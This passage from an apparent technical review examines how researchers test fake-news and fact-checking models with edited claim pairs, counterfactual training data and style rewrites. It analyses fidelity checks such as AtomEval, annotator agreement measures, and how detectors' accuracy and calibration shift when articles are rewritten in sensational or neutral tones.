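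Even the 71% overstates how well Grover recognised falsehood. The researchers labelled an answer false if it contained any false statement, so false answers tended to be longer. A classifier given only an answer's length was right 56% of the time. Grover's accuracy fell to 62% on answers of up to ten words.

People also needed facts to judge the answers well. One volunteer who judged them without looking anything up had an F1 of 0.68, slightly below the detector's 0.71. Another, who could consult outside sources, reached 0.84.

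Grover dates from 2019, and later models have far more factual knowledge. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) used models to paraphrase a fact and then change one phrase to make it plausibly false, such as changing a person's birthplace from Scotland to Ireland. GPT-4 Turbo classified 59.9% of the sentences correctly but flagged only 23% of the false ones. When it reasoned step by step first, its accuracy rose to 74.0% and it flagged 58% of the false sentences. The true and false versions differ so little in style that the improvement probably came from better use of the model's factual knowledge.

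### Recent models and edited numbers

Recent contrast tests for fact-checking have concentrated on numbers, which are easy to edit without changing the style. Aarnes and Setty (2025), in *NumPert*, took claims that professional fact-checkers had judged true or false, edited the numbers and checked every edit by hand. The models received evidence with each claim. Some edits made a true claim false, while others only reworded it, for example by changing "25 percent" to "between 20 and 30 percent". These are the shares that two models labelled correctly, without examples in the prompt:

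| Version of a true claim | Correct label | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | True | 76% | 83% |
| Range that includes the real number | True | 73% | 44% |
| Range that excludes the real number | False | 92% | 93% |
| Random number | False | 89% | 97% |
| Negative number | False | 33% | 55% |
| Number hidden behind "#" signs | False | 20% | 26% |

Gemini's results on ranges show why a test needs edits that preserve the label. It rejected 93% of the false ranges but also more than half of the true ones, so much of its success on the false ranges may reflect a general tendency to reject ranges. GPT-5 distinguished the two much better, though it too was more accurate on false claims than on true ones. The study never edited a false claim to make it true, so any model that tends to answer "false" has an advantage on its label-changing edits.

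The low scores on hidden numbers are harder to interpret. The dataset labels "a rate of ####" false, but a reader could reasonably call it incomplete, or accept it because the rest of the sentence matches the evidence.

The same labelling rule affects the headline result of *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026). GPT-5.4 Pro averaged 74.0% on claims that an edit had made false. It scored 17% on hidden numbers and 39% on negative ones, but between 86% and 93% on each of the other four types. This model therefore detects most ordinary changes to a number when it is given the evidence.

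### Training on edited texts

Researchers also train models on edited pairs, called *counterfactually augmented data*. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) introduced this approach in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They paid crowd workers to turn positive film reviews into negative ones and vice versa, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes.

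A simple word-based classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews was right on 80% of original test reviews but only 51% of edited ones. When trained on the edited reviews instead, it was right on 91% of edited reviews and 58% of originals. Trained on both sets, it was right on 84% of originals and 87% of edited reviews.

The combination works because it breaks the link between a shortcut and the label. In the original reviews, "horror" tended to appear with negative opinions and "romantic" with positive ones. The workers changed the opinion but kept the genre, so in the combined data each genre appeared about equally often with both labels, and the genre words no longer predicted the label.

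A BERT model trained on the combined set scored 95% on edited reviews, while one trained on the same number of original reviews scored 86%, so more data alone did not have the same effect. The model trained on the combined set also did better on Amazon product reviews (85% against 80%) but slightly worse on the original film reviews.

Fact-checking models show an even larger effect. In Aarnes and Setty's 2026 study, the small model Qwen3-8B, before any extra training, correctly judged 86% of true claims and 63% of claims that an edit had made false. Training on unedited claims raised its accuracy on true claims to 96% but cut its accuracy on edited ones to 9%, so it did better on an ordinary test but rarely detected changed numbers. Training on both kinds of claims gave 93% accuracy on true claims and 98% on edited ones.

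The model might have learned to recognise edits instead of comparing numbers. Sorting the edited claims by how far the new number was from the old one tests this. Training helped by 7.5 percentage points when the new number was within 10% of the original, but by 2.9 points when it differed by more than 100%. If the model had learned to recognise edits, it should have improved equally on all of them, or most on the conspicuous ones.

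Even so, the trained model learned only a narrow skill. On VitaminC, where the number changes in the evidence and the claim stays the same, its accuracy was 78%, compared with 91% for the untrained model. It got 54% of pairs fully right, compared with 84%. If its errors on the two halves of each pair had been independent, it would have got about 58% of pairs fully right. The actual figure was lower because, when it failed, it nearly always gave the same verdict to both versions. For example, it accepted "$24.9 million" as support for "grossed more than $25 million". It seems to have learned to check whether two numbers are close, which was enough for the edited claims it trained on but not for claims about a minimum or maximum.

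Training and testing also call for different kinds of edits. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue that minimal edits produce simplistic training data. They had a language model write looser variants with more varied wording, which in some settings trained better sentiment classifiers than edits made by hand. Looser variants would not suit a test of content against style, because the style might change along with the facts.

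### How edited pairs can mislead

Editing can leave traces that a model can detect. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell edited reviews from originals, it was right 77% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. It therefore helps to edit both from true to false and from false to true, and to include edits that leave the label unchanged.

Fact-checking data make such pairs difficult to build, because fact-checkers mostly review false claims. In the collection of reviews behind *VeriTaS* (2026), a fact-checking benchmark, only about 0.3% concerned fully accurate claims. *VeriTaS* therefore used language models to turn about 32,000 false or misleading claims into accurate ones. It then marked 23% of the corrected claims for exclusion because people would be unlikely to share them. Some were too specific, for example. Without this step, a model could have learned to treat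 dull, over-precise claims as true.

**Edits that do not change the label.** In the stylometry study, volunteers accepted many of the articles with altered negations as real. Schuster and colleagues examined those articles and found that the added negation had changed the meaning in only 60% of them. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) offers a better way to check edits. Annotators saw each edit highlighted in a research paper and judged that 90% of the edits damaged the paper's argument, 91% were plausible and 79% were minimal.

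Even a few wrong labels can lower group scores. If 10% of the labels are wrong, independently of one another, a perfect model would be marked fully right on only 66% of four-item groups.

Implausible edits are a poor test of whether a model knows a fact. If the edited report said that Apollo 11 landed in 1869, a model could reject it without knowing the real date. The same is true of an edit that contradicts another sentence. For example, the false version about Collins would have contradicted the report if it had also said that only two astronauts walked on the Moon. A believable wrong value, such as a date one month off, is a better test. Editors can also ask people to guess which version is true without looking it up, and discard the pairs that most of them get right.

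**Facts the model has not learned.** A model can fail a pair because it has not learned the relevant fact. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of small language models, used pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". It first had Qwen2.5-1.5B complete 200 sentences from a standard collection of facts, and the model supplied the right fact in only 64 (32%). That is a lower bound on how many it had learned, since a model may have learned a fact but continue the sentence differently. Still, running this check before the main test lets researchers score learned and unlearned facts separately.

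Events after a model's training data ends need the same treatment, and labels can also go out of date. The claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had "failed to ever win a Wimbledon title" was true until July 2019, when she won one. A model whose training data ended that June would now misjudge the claim, however well it used content. Supplying dated evidence solves this, but the test then measures how well the model compares two texts instead of how it judges an article on its own. Pairs about recent events are still worth including as a separate group, since models may rely more on style when judging them.

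## Rewriting the style and proving that the facts survived

The two texts in an edited pair differ in a fact but share the same style. The reverse test uses a *style rewrite*, a version of a text in another tone or register that should keep every claim.

Style rewrites are harder to control than edited pairs. An editor who changes one date knows exactly what changed, but a style rewrite alters nearly every sentence, and any alteration can affect the meaning. For example, the Apollo 11 report's "The crew brought back about 22 kilograms of rock and soil" could become "The crew hauled home a STAGGERING load of Moon rock!" This rewrite changes the tone as intended but omits the weight and the soil.

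Suppose a model labels 20 of 100 true articles false, and 30 of them false after a sensational rewrite. The ten additional verdicts could be an effect of style, but they are correct if the rewriting introduced errors into those ten articles and the model detected them.

### Choosing the feature, the rewriter and the texts

The broadest option is to imitate a publisher's whole style, as Wu, Guo and Hooi did in their CNN and tabloid rewrites. They also made four versions of each training article, one each in an objective, neutral, sensational and emotionally triggering tone. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) reused both collections to test three small models.

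A publisher's style combines tone, sentence length, use of quotations and choice of detail, so a changed verdict doesn't show which of them mattered. Other studies vary something narrower:

- *Sentiment.* Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026), in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, gave news articles a positive, negative or neutral tone. They call their framework AdSent.
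- *Register.* Lai had entertainment stories rewritten as hard news.
- *Persuasion technique.* Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, added devices such as slogans and appeals to popularity to short claims.
- *A single word.* Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, inserted one decorative or cautious word, such as "notably" or "approximately", into claims from scientific papers. In other conditions, a model rewrote the whole claim, for example to correct its grammar or make it more cautious.

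Inserting one word makes the change easy to see, but it alters the style much less than a tabloid rewrite would.

All of these studies used language models as rewriters, which makes large tests affordable but makes the results depend on one model's habits. Singh and colleagues warn that GPT-3.5's sensational rewrites may all share an alarmist register, so their findings may partly reflect GPT-3.5's habits. A second rewriter is a good check. When Wu, Ho and colleagues used one on part of their data, the effects of cautious wording were similar, but one effect of persuasive wording almost disappeared. The rewriter should also not be one of the models under test, because a model may favour its own phrasing. In Lai's study, DeepSeek-V3.2 both rewrote the stories and judged them.

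Researchers also have to decide which texts to rewrite. Lai rewrote only true articles, which is enough to measure false positives but can't show whether a sober style also helps false articles pass. Making true articles sensational and false ones sober produces only two of the four combinations of truth and style. To get all four, researchers need every article in every style. They also need a control version that the same model has paraphrased without changing the tone. Any difference in the detector's verdicts between the original and the control comes from the paraphrasing, and any further difference between the control and the restyled version comes from the style.

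### When new wording makes a new claim

The line between wording and claim is often unclear, so reviewers need a rule. Wu, Ho and colleagues gave their annotators a useful one for difficult cases: the claim has changed if any possible evidence would support one version but not the other.

By this rule, "our fantastic method is 20% better" makes the same factual claim as "our method is 20% better", because no evidence could show that the method is not fantastic. "Approximately 20% better" is a different claim, since a result of 21% would support it but not "20% better". Adding a cautious word like "approximately" can therefore change the claim, even though it looks like a change of tone.

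The rule is hard to apply consistently. The same guidelines treat "consistently outperforms" and "arguably outperforms" as equivalent, but a table in which a method wins nine of ten comparisons might support only the second.

Vagueness causes similar problems in the study by Leite and colleagues. One of their techniques, obfuscation, turned "50 days" into "approximately one and a half months" and "Thanksgiving" into "holiday season". If the true figure were 45 days, the original would be false and the rewrite true, so a model that accepted only the rewrite would be judging the content correctly.

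### How AtomEval checks a rewrite

*AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how often rewrites change the claim, using models that judge claims against evidence. Another model rewrote false claims that the judging model had correctly rejected, while the evidence stayed the same. The usual measure, the attack success rate (ASR), counts every rewrite that the judging model no longer rejects.

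One false claim was "Reign Over Me is an American film made in 2010", but the evidence gave the year as 2007. Two rewrites of the claim changed the verdict. GPT-4.1's rewrite attributed the 2010 date to insider reports, while Mistral-7B's replaced 2010 with 2007 and added a rumour about 2005. Both count towards the ASR, but Mistral-7B's rewrite no longer contains the false claim.

AtomEval splits a claim into *atoms*, each with a subject, a relation, an object and modifiers. Modifiers are details that affect whether the statement is true, such as dates, quantities, places and negations. In the film claim, the subject could be "Reign Over Me", the relation "is", the object "American film" and the modifier "made in 2010".

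The program turns each atom of the original claim back into a sentence and uses a natural language inference model to test whether the rewrite entails it. Separate rules compare details such as dates, quantities and words like "only". A rewrite passes only if it preserves every original atom.

For each of N claims, let F be 1 if the rewrite changed the verdict and 0 if it did not, and let H be 1 if the rewrite passed the check and 0 if it failed. The raw rate and the validity-aware rate (VASR) are then:

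ASR = (1/N) × Σ F

VASR = (1/N) × Σ (F × H)

The original claim must follow from the rewrite, but the rewrite may add details. Another false claim in the study was "Danger UXB is a desk" (it is a television series). "Danger UXB is a piece of furniture" fails the check because a piece of furniture need not be a desk. A version about "a type of desk introduced in the late 20th century" passes despite the extra detail. "Danger UXB is a television series" also fails, but the ASR counts it as a successful attack because it changed the verdict, even though the model was right to accept it.

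### How often the claim survived

Cen and colleagues took 400 refuted claims from FEVER. GPT-4.1 and Mistral-7B each rewrote every claim in five ways, producing 4,000 rewrites. The table shows the results of a fact-checking model based on Gemma-7B for four of the five ways. The model had correctly rejected 375 of the original claims.

| Type of rewrite | Rewriter | ASR | VASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday wording | GPT-4.1 | 17.07% | 2.40% |
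| Everyday wording | Mistral-7B | 40.53% | 4.80% |
| More complex claim | GPT-4.1 | 8.00% | 7.47% |
| More complex claim | Mistral-7B | 68.27% | 8.80% |
| Details removed or weakened | GPT-4.1 | 41.07% | 2.13% |
| Details removed or weakened | Mistral-7B | 78.40% | 0.27% |
| Unsupported detail added | GPT-4.1 | 2.93% | 2.93% |
| Unsupported detail added | Mistral-7B | 41.87% | 6.67% |

In the most extreme case, the rate drops from 78.40% to 0.27% because 294 rewrites changed the verdict but only one of them kept the claim. This is not very surprising, since the rewriter's task was to remove or weaken details. The rows for everyday wording matter more for tests of style, and most of the apparent successes disappear there too.

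Rewrites changed the verdict 2,644 times across both fact-checking models (the other was based on BERT) and all types of rewrite. The claim survived in 642 of those cases, or 24%. In a further test that supports this finding, the researchers had GPT-4.1 restore the original claim, with as few edits as possible, in 40 rewrites that had changed the verdict but failed the check. Only nine of the repaired versions still changed the verdict.

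The results also depend on the rewriter. With the BERT model and more complex claims, Mistral-7B had a higher ASR than GPT-4.1 (90% against 57%) but a lower VASR (15% against 52%). A study that used only Mistral-7B and didn't check whether the facts survived would have greatly overestimated the effect of wording.

### What AtomEval's own errors imply

Two annotators labelled 400 of the rewrites by hand. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.84. (*Kappa* measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.) AtomEval matched their final labels 87.5% of the time. Its precision was 80.95% and its recall 94.44%, which correspond to these counts:

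| | Claim kept (human label) | Claim changed (human label) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by AtomEval | 170 | 40 |
| Failed by AtomEval | 10 | 180 |

The errors lean towards leniency. About 19% of the rewrites that passed had changed the claim, so the VASR may still be too high. The share would be larger in a batch with more bad rewrites. If only 10% of the rewrites in a batch kept the claim and the error rates stayed the same, just 37% of those that passed would be sound. (The error rates do vary, since AtomEval passed only one of the 294 rewrites in the extreme case.)

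The one-way check is also too lenient for a study of style. In about 70% of the changed verdicts that count towards the VASR, the rewrite added facts that the evidence did not support. A model might reasonably respond to those facts. Even GPT-4.1's version of the film claim attributed it to insiders, and it can be true that insiders reported something false. A test of style needs a two-way check, in which the rewrite must also follow from the original.

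AtomEval works on single-sentence claims. News articles are harder because they contain many claims. If an article makes 30 claims and each independently has a 99% chance of surviving a rewrite, all 30 survive in only 74% of rewrites. Researchers can identify the claims that decide the article's label, reject any rewrite that changes one of them, and count smaller changes separately.

### Why similarity scores miss a changed year

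Researchers often check rewrites with a similarity score instead. A model turns each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar meanings, and the score measures how close two embeddings are. Sentences that date the same film to 2010 and to 2007 have close embeddings because they share their subject, grammar and nearly all their words, and the two years appear in similar contexts in the model's training data. The score reflects the whole sentence, so it can stay high when a rewrite makes the sentence false by changing one number.

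Cen and colleagues tested such a filter with a minimum similarity of 0.65. For GPT-4.1's rewrites with details removed, the filter lowered the success rate on the Gemma model only from 41.07% to 40.27%, while the claim check lowered it to 2.13%.

A stricter threshold would reject good rewrites, because a large change of style also lowers the score. For this reason, Leite and colleagues didn't filter by similarity. One slogan in their study scored only 0.45 on a related measure, although it was still false in the same way for the purposes of the label.

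### Fidelity checks in other studies

In the AdSent study, one expert compared 30 rewritten political articles with their originals, ten for each sentiment. The facts survived in all ten neutral rewrites and seven of the negative ones, with the positive ones in between. The negative rewrites did worst mostly because the rewriter had altered quotations to make them negative.

These samples are very small. Even if a quarter of all neutral rewrites changed a fact, a sample of ten would contain no changed facts about 6% of the time. The result for negative rewrites is more worrying, because one of the study's main tests used negative rewrites of true articles and positive rewrites of false ones. A true article with a distorted quotation is no longer entirely true, so some of the verdicts that Tahmasebi and colleagues counted as errors may have been reasonable.

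The rewrites in the entertainment-news study lost detail. Lai reviewed ten of them by hand and found that nine kept the key facts well enough. But the average length fell from 231 words to 139, and only about 52% of named entities, such as people and places, remained. (The true figure may be higher if the measure missed shortened names.) GPT-5.2 labeled more stories fake after they were rewritten, but the missing names and details could explain that as easily as the sober style.

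Leite and colleagues checked whether rewrites kept the original claim's label, which is a weaker requirement than keeping the claim itself. Annotators judged 690 rewritten claims against the evidence without seeing the originals. The team then dropped 8 of its 23 persuasion techniques because they preserved the label in 80% of cases or fewer. Among the remaining techniques, fewer than 1.5% of the rewrites turned a true claim false or a false one true. However, a rewrite can turn a false claim into a different false claim that has the same label but may be harder to refute.

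### Why two measures of agreement can differ so much

Wu, Ho and colleagues had four of the paper's authors compare rewrites with the original scientific claims, without knowing which kind of rewrite they were seeing. They found the meaning unchanged in 81.8% of 391 judgements. The share ranged from 74.5% for rewrites meant to impress reviewers to 90.0% for a single decorative word.

These figures probably overstate how often cautious rewrites kept the original claim. Before sampling those rewrites, the team removed any that placed a hedge just before a number, comparison or similar detail, which excluded 26% of the fully cautious rewrites. Annotators judged the claim unchanged in 78.1% of those sampled from the rest. If every excluded rewrite changed the claim, about 58% of all the fully cautious rewrites kept it.

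Two annotators judged the same rewrite in 109 cases and agreed in 78.9% of them. Yet kappa was only 0.25, while another measure of agreement, Gwet's AC1, was 0.71. Both use the same formula:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa and AC1 differ in how they estimate chance agreement. For kappa, it is the agreement expected if annotators guessed labels in the proportions they actually used. Here, 83% of the labels were "unchanged", so chance agreement is 0.83² + 0.17², or about 0.72. That leaves little room for agreement above chance, and the observed agreement of 0.789 gives a kappa of (0.789 − 0.718) / (1 − 0.718), or 0.25. AC1's estimate of chance agreement is lower when one label dominates. For two labels, it is 2 × 0.83 × 0.17, or 0.28, which gives an AC1 of 0.71.

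A low kappa can therefore mislead when nearly all labels are the same, because even annotators who rarely disagree can get a poor score. But the high AC1 doesn't mean the annotators could reliably identify bad rewrites. The published percentages imply that at least one annotator saw a changed meaning in 30 of the 109 cases, and both did in only 7. Studies should report these counts along with any agreement score.

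### Accepting or rejecting a rewrite

Researchers should decide which rewrites to accept before they see any verdicts. They should first check that the rewrite keeps every claim in the original and adds none. Simple rules can compare numbers, dates, names, negations and hedges. Quotations should stay word for word. An automatic check like AtomEval's can then reject the obvious failures.

Two people should review each rewrite in a random sample of those that pass. They should see both versions so they can compare the claims, but not the model's verdicts or the purpose of the rewrite. The sample needs to be large, because finding no changed claims among n rewrites only shows, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 3/n. That limit is 3% for 100 rewrites, but more than 25% for 10. After the test, reviewers should also check a mix of rewrites that changed the verdict and rewrites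 that didn't, since bad rewrites may be especially common among those that changed it.

Reviewers should also confirm that the style changed. They could adapt a method from *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (Qiu, Chen and Li, 2025). In that study, a language model wrote abstracts of the same research in the styles of 30 invented or well-known writers, at about the same length as the original. A second model read two abstracts at a time and picked the one with the stronger claims. It agreed with the majority of human judges in 88.4% of comparisons.

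For a test of style, judges should pick the more sensational text rather than the one with the stronger claim, because a stronger claim may be a different claim. Sober rewrites need this check as much as sensational ones. Two-thirds of the styles Qiu and colleagues tried made the prose more forceful than the original abstracts, and restrained styles were harder to produce.

Researchers should report how many rewrites they discarded and why, separately for true and false texts and for each style. They should count refusals too, since a rewriter may refuse false articles more often than true ones. If one version of an article fails, they should leave out all its versions so that every style is tested on the same articles.

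## How verdicts on news articles change when the style is rewritten

The best-known rewriting test of news detectors, and one of the oldest, comes from a study that Wu and colleagues first released in 2023. They used GPT-3.5 to rewrite test articles from PolitiFact, GossipCop and LUN, putting true articles in the style of the *National Enquirer* and false ones in the style of CNN. This is a *reversed pairing*, because the true texts are sensational and the false ones are sober.

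All 13 detectors scored lower on the rewritten articles, by 3 to 38 points. The table shows three of the detectors. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 for true articles and the F1 for false articles.

| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.4 → 76.2 | 74.1 → 71.0 | 82.1 → 52.5 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 69.6 → 42.1 | 56.3 → 39.6 | 80.0 → 59.6 |
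| LLaMA2-13B, prompted | 63.2 → 33.2 | 53.5 → 25.8 | 71.0 → 32.6 |

LLaMA2-13B lost 38 points on LUN. It had no training on the task, so style can mislead a detector even without skewed training data. RoBERTa lost much more on LUN than on the other two datasets, probably because LUN labels articles by publisher and includes satire, so much of the difference between its two classes was already stylistic.

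### Why a score below chance says more

When half the articles are true, accuracy can fall to 50% for many reasons. For example, the rewriting may have garbled the articles, or the model may have started calling everything false.

Neither general suspicion nor confusion can explain a score below 50%. Accuracy on a balanced set is the average of the share of true articles the model accepts and the share of false articles it flags, so it drops below 50% only if the model flags true articles more often than false ones. Some difference between the two groups must push the verdicts the wrong way. In a reversed pairing, that difference is either the style or errors that the rewriter introduced into the true articles.

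F1 hides this distinction. A model that calls every article false has an accuracy of 50% but a macro-F1 of only 33.3, so GPT-3.5's scores of 42.1 and 39.6 could mean either a collapse into one answer or a real reversal. On a balanced set, only an accuracy below 50% can produce a macro-F1 below 33.3. LLaMA2-13B was below that line on all three datasets, though on PolitiFact by just a tenth of a point. (Refusals and unusable answers could also have lowered its score.)

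### Which imitation did the damage

Wu and colleagues also made versions that imitated *The Sun* and *The New York Times*, which gave them four test sets. These are LLaMA2-13B's F1 scores on PolitiFact:

| | False articles as CNN | False articles as *The New York Times* |
|---|---|---|
| True articles as the *National Enquirer* | 33.2 | 34.5 |
| True articles as *The Sun* | 53.6 | 55.5 |

The score changed by about 20 points depending on which tabloid the true articles imitated, but it hardly changed with the choice of respectable publisher for the false articles. GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern, with a difference of about 15 points. For these two models, much of the drop in score depended on how the true articles were written.

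One possible reason is that GPT-3.5's imitation of the *National Enquirer* was more lurid. Another is that it added invented details. The instruction was only to rewrite the article "using the style of" the publisher, not to keep the facts, and a convincing imitation of a gossip magazine might well include a made-up anonymous insider. A model would have some justification for rejecting such an article.

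### Accuracy collapses and confidence barely moves

Singh and colleagues tested three newer models on the same four test sets in November 2026. They asked each model whether an article was real or fake news, offered the two answers as options A and B in random order, and took the probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence. The table shows accuracy on the original articles and on the rewritten set, out of four, that lowered accuracy the most.

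| Model | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 74.4% → 33.3% | 59.6% → 32.8% | 86.9% → 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.7% → 32.2% | 62.3% → 31.4% | 88.7% → 40.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.4% → 36.7% | 58.5% → 35.7% | 77.3% → 40.3% |

All nine scores and their 95% confidence intervals are below 50%, even on PolitiFact, which has only 90 test articles. The models did worse than chance, flagging true articles more often than false ones.

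Singh and colleagues did not publish separate error rates for true and false articles, but a minimum error rate for true articles can be worked out from their results. On LUN, LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy was about 37% when the true articles imitated the *National Enquirer* and about 59% when they imitated *The Sun*. The false articles can be held constant in this comparison, so the 22-point gap must come from the true articles. These make up half the set, so accuracy on them differed by about 44 points, and the model must have rejected at least 44% of them in the *National Enquirer* style.

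The study was mainly about confidence. A model is well *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right on about 80% of the articles where it is 80% confident. To measure *calibration error*, the researchers sorted verdicts into ten bands by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, weighting each band by its number of verdicts. If a model is 95% confident about each of 100 articles and gets 60 right, its calibration error is 0.35.

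On the original LUN articles, LLaMA-3-8B had an accuracy of 0.869 and a calibration error of just 0.016. Its confidence could be taken almost at face value. Averaged over the four rewritten sets, its accuracy was 0.486 and its calibration error 0.335. (The accuracy of 0.371 in the table is for the worst set.)

Singh and colleagues describe the models as just as confident as before, which is nearly right. The gap between average confidence and accuracy can't exceed the calibration error, so LLaMA's average confidence on the rewrites was at most 0.82 (accuracy of 0.486 plus calibration error of 0.335). On the originals it was at least 0.85. Its confidence therefore fell by at least three percentage points, while its accuracy fell by 38. Someone who sent only the low-confidence verdicts to a human reviewer would have missed most of the new errors.

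The researchers also looked at how the verdict formed inside the network. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and a technique called the *logit lens* converts the state after each layer into a provisional answer. On the original articles, the answer settled in the upper layers, and its confidence rose too high before falling in the last few layers. On the rewritten articles, the last few layers largely failed to correct this overconfidence.

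### Sensational rewrites cause most of the damage

In the reversed pairing, true and false articles change in opposite directions, so the overall score does not show which change affects it. Singh and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison in which all articles, true and false, had the same tone, either objective, neutral, sensational or emotionally triggering. They used the rewritten versions from Wu and colleagues.

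Rewriting articles in the two sober tones had little effect. Calibration error changed by between −0.03 and +0.10, and accuracy on GossipCop rose slightly. The two emotional tones raised calibration error by between 0.22 and 0.40 and reduced accuracy to between 58% and 83% of its original level.

Those accuracies are close to what the models would have scored by calling nearly every emotional article false. They would then have been right half the time, which is between 56% and 85% of their original test accuracies in the table above. The match is only suggestive, because this comparison used training articles, on which the models' original accuracy may have been different.

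Singh and colleagues point out another possibility, that GPT-3.5's sensational prose is so unlike ordinary text that a model would do worse on any task that involved reading it, even one where truth is irrelevant.

### Neutral rewrites that let false articles pass

In the AdSent study, Tahmasebi and colleagues came to what looks like the opposite conclusion. They began with the idea that true news tends to be positive and false news negative, so their main test made true articles negative and false ones positive. These are the losses in macro-F1:

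| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 81.3 → 59.8 | 74.1 → 58.0 |
| SheepDog, fine-tuned | 89.9 → 78.4 | 77.1 → 70.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, prompted | 72.7 → 67.7 | 54.4 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 58.4 → 53.3 | 46.8 → 41.4 |

SheepDog is the detector that Wu and colleagues trained to disregard style. The prompted models lost only about five points, but they started from lower scores. Some of the losses may also be justified, because negative rewriting distorted some quotations.

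The researchers then gave all the articles the same tone, and LLaMA-3.1-8B performed worst when that tone was neutral. Its F1 on PolitiFact was 72.7 on the originals, 68.9 on negative versions, 64.2 on positive versions and 59.3 on neutral ones. The order was the same on GossipCop. With neutral wording, the model accepted 89% of the true PolitiFact articles but flagged only 36% of the false ones, down from about half with the original wording.

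Tahmasebi and colleagues conclude that models tend to classify neutral articles as real and emotional ones, whether positive or negative, as fake. This would explain why their main test affected the prompted models so little. Both halves of that test were emotional, so the most important cue, emotional versus neutral tone, hardly differed between true and false articles.

### Can one rule explain both results?

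Sober rewrites were almost harmless in one study and the most harmful in the other. Both results could follow from the same rule: neutral prose makes a model more likely to label an article true, and emotional prose makes it more likely to label it false. The models may differ in how often they label the original articles true. The table shows two invented models that follow this rule.

| | Original | All sober | All sensational |
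|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting model: true articles flagged | 5% | 2% | 25% |
| Trusting model: false articles flagged | 50% | 30% | 68% |
| **Trusting model: accuracy** | 72.5% | 64% | 71.5% |
| Suspicious model: true articles flagged | 15% | 10% | 80% |
| Suspicious model: false articles flagged | 85% | 80% | 98% |
| **Suspicious model: accuracy** | 85% | 85% | 59% |

The trusting model already accepts nearly every true article, so rewriting articles in sober prose can do little except make it accept more false ones. Sensational prose makes it flag more articles of both kinds, and the extra false articles it catches are roughly offset by the true ones it wrongly flags. The suspicious model catches most false articles in any tone, so sensational prose can only slightly improve its detection but can make it wrongly flag many more true articles.

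LLaMA-3.1-8B resembled the trusting model in AdSent. We can't tell whether the models in the layer-wise study resembled the suspicious one without their error rates for each tone, split by true and false articles. Under the rule, sensational rewriting should raise the share flagged in both groups. If strange prose merely confused the models, their verdicts should drift towards guessing, so the share flagged should rise among true articles and fall among false ones.

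A model's starting point also depends on how researchers ask the question, which makes the explanation more plausible. Both studies tested Qwen2.5-7B, but AdSent asked for a one-word answer and the layer-wise study offered lettered options. On the original PolitiFact articles, the model had an F1 of 58.4 in AdSent. In the layer-wise study its accuracy was 76.7%, which on a balanced set implies a macro-F1 of at least 75. AdSent also ran its models at reduced numerical precision, so the wording may not account for the whole difference.

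### Larger and newer models

The models in these studies are small or old, but *MANTIS* (October 2026) covers seven prompted models, including two with at least 70 billion parameters and the recent DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

The team used three kinds of reversed pairing. The first made true articles read like tabloids and false ones like mainstream news. The second made true articles more emotional and false ones neutral. The third changed what the team calls *dissemination framing*, so that true articles invited readers to react or share, while false ones were framed as useful public information. The table shows accuracy on PolitiFact for four of the prompted models, with a fine-tuned detector for comparison.

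| Model | Original | Tabloid or mainstream | Emotional or neutral | Engagement or public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 55.6% | 60.0% | 54.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.4% | 61.1% | 64.4% | 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80.0% | 63.3% | 68.9% | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.1% | 65.6% | 63.3% | 62.2% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 89.9% | 81.8% | 90.0% | 81.9% |

Scores also fell for the larger and newer prompted models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the highest original score of the prompted models and still lost between 16 and 19 points.

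However, none of the prompted models fell below 50% on the English datasets. Qwen2.5-7B was right on 60.0% of the PolitiFact articles with tabloid and mainstream styles, compared with 32.2% on the worst set in the older, layer-wise study. Both tests used the same original articles, but the prompts and the instructions to the rewriter differed. *MANTIS* instructed GPT-5-mini to keep every number, date and attribution, copy quotations word for word and avoid exaggeration. Two annotators found that 58 of 60 sampled rewrites, half of them English, had kept the factual claims. Some of the lost accuracy in the older study may therefore have come from invented details, although the milder style in *MANTIS* could also explain the difference.

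Accuracy can fall below chance even with careful instructions. On Weibo21, a collection of Chinese social media news, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 67.0% to 43.2% with the emotional pairing and to 36.0% with the engagement pairing. The other three models tested there stayed above 50%.

The published scores also show that the additional errors DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made on the rewritten articles were all in one class. The PolitiFact test set has 45 true and 45 false articles, and only one split of the correct verdicts between the classes fits both the accuracy and the macro-F1. On the originals, the model was right about all 45 articles in one class and 28 in the other. When the articles were rewritten in tabloid and mainstream styles, it was still right about all 45 in the first class but only 14 in the second.

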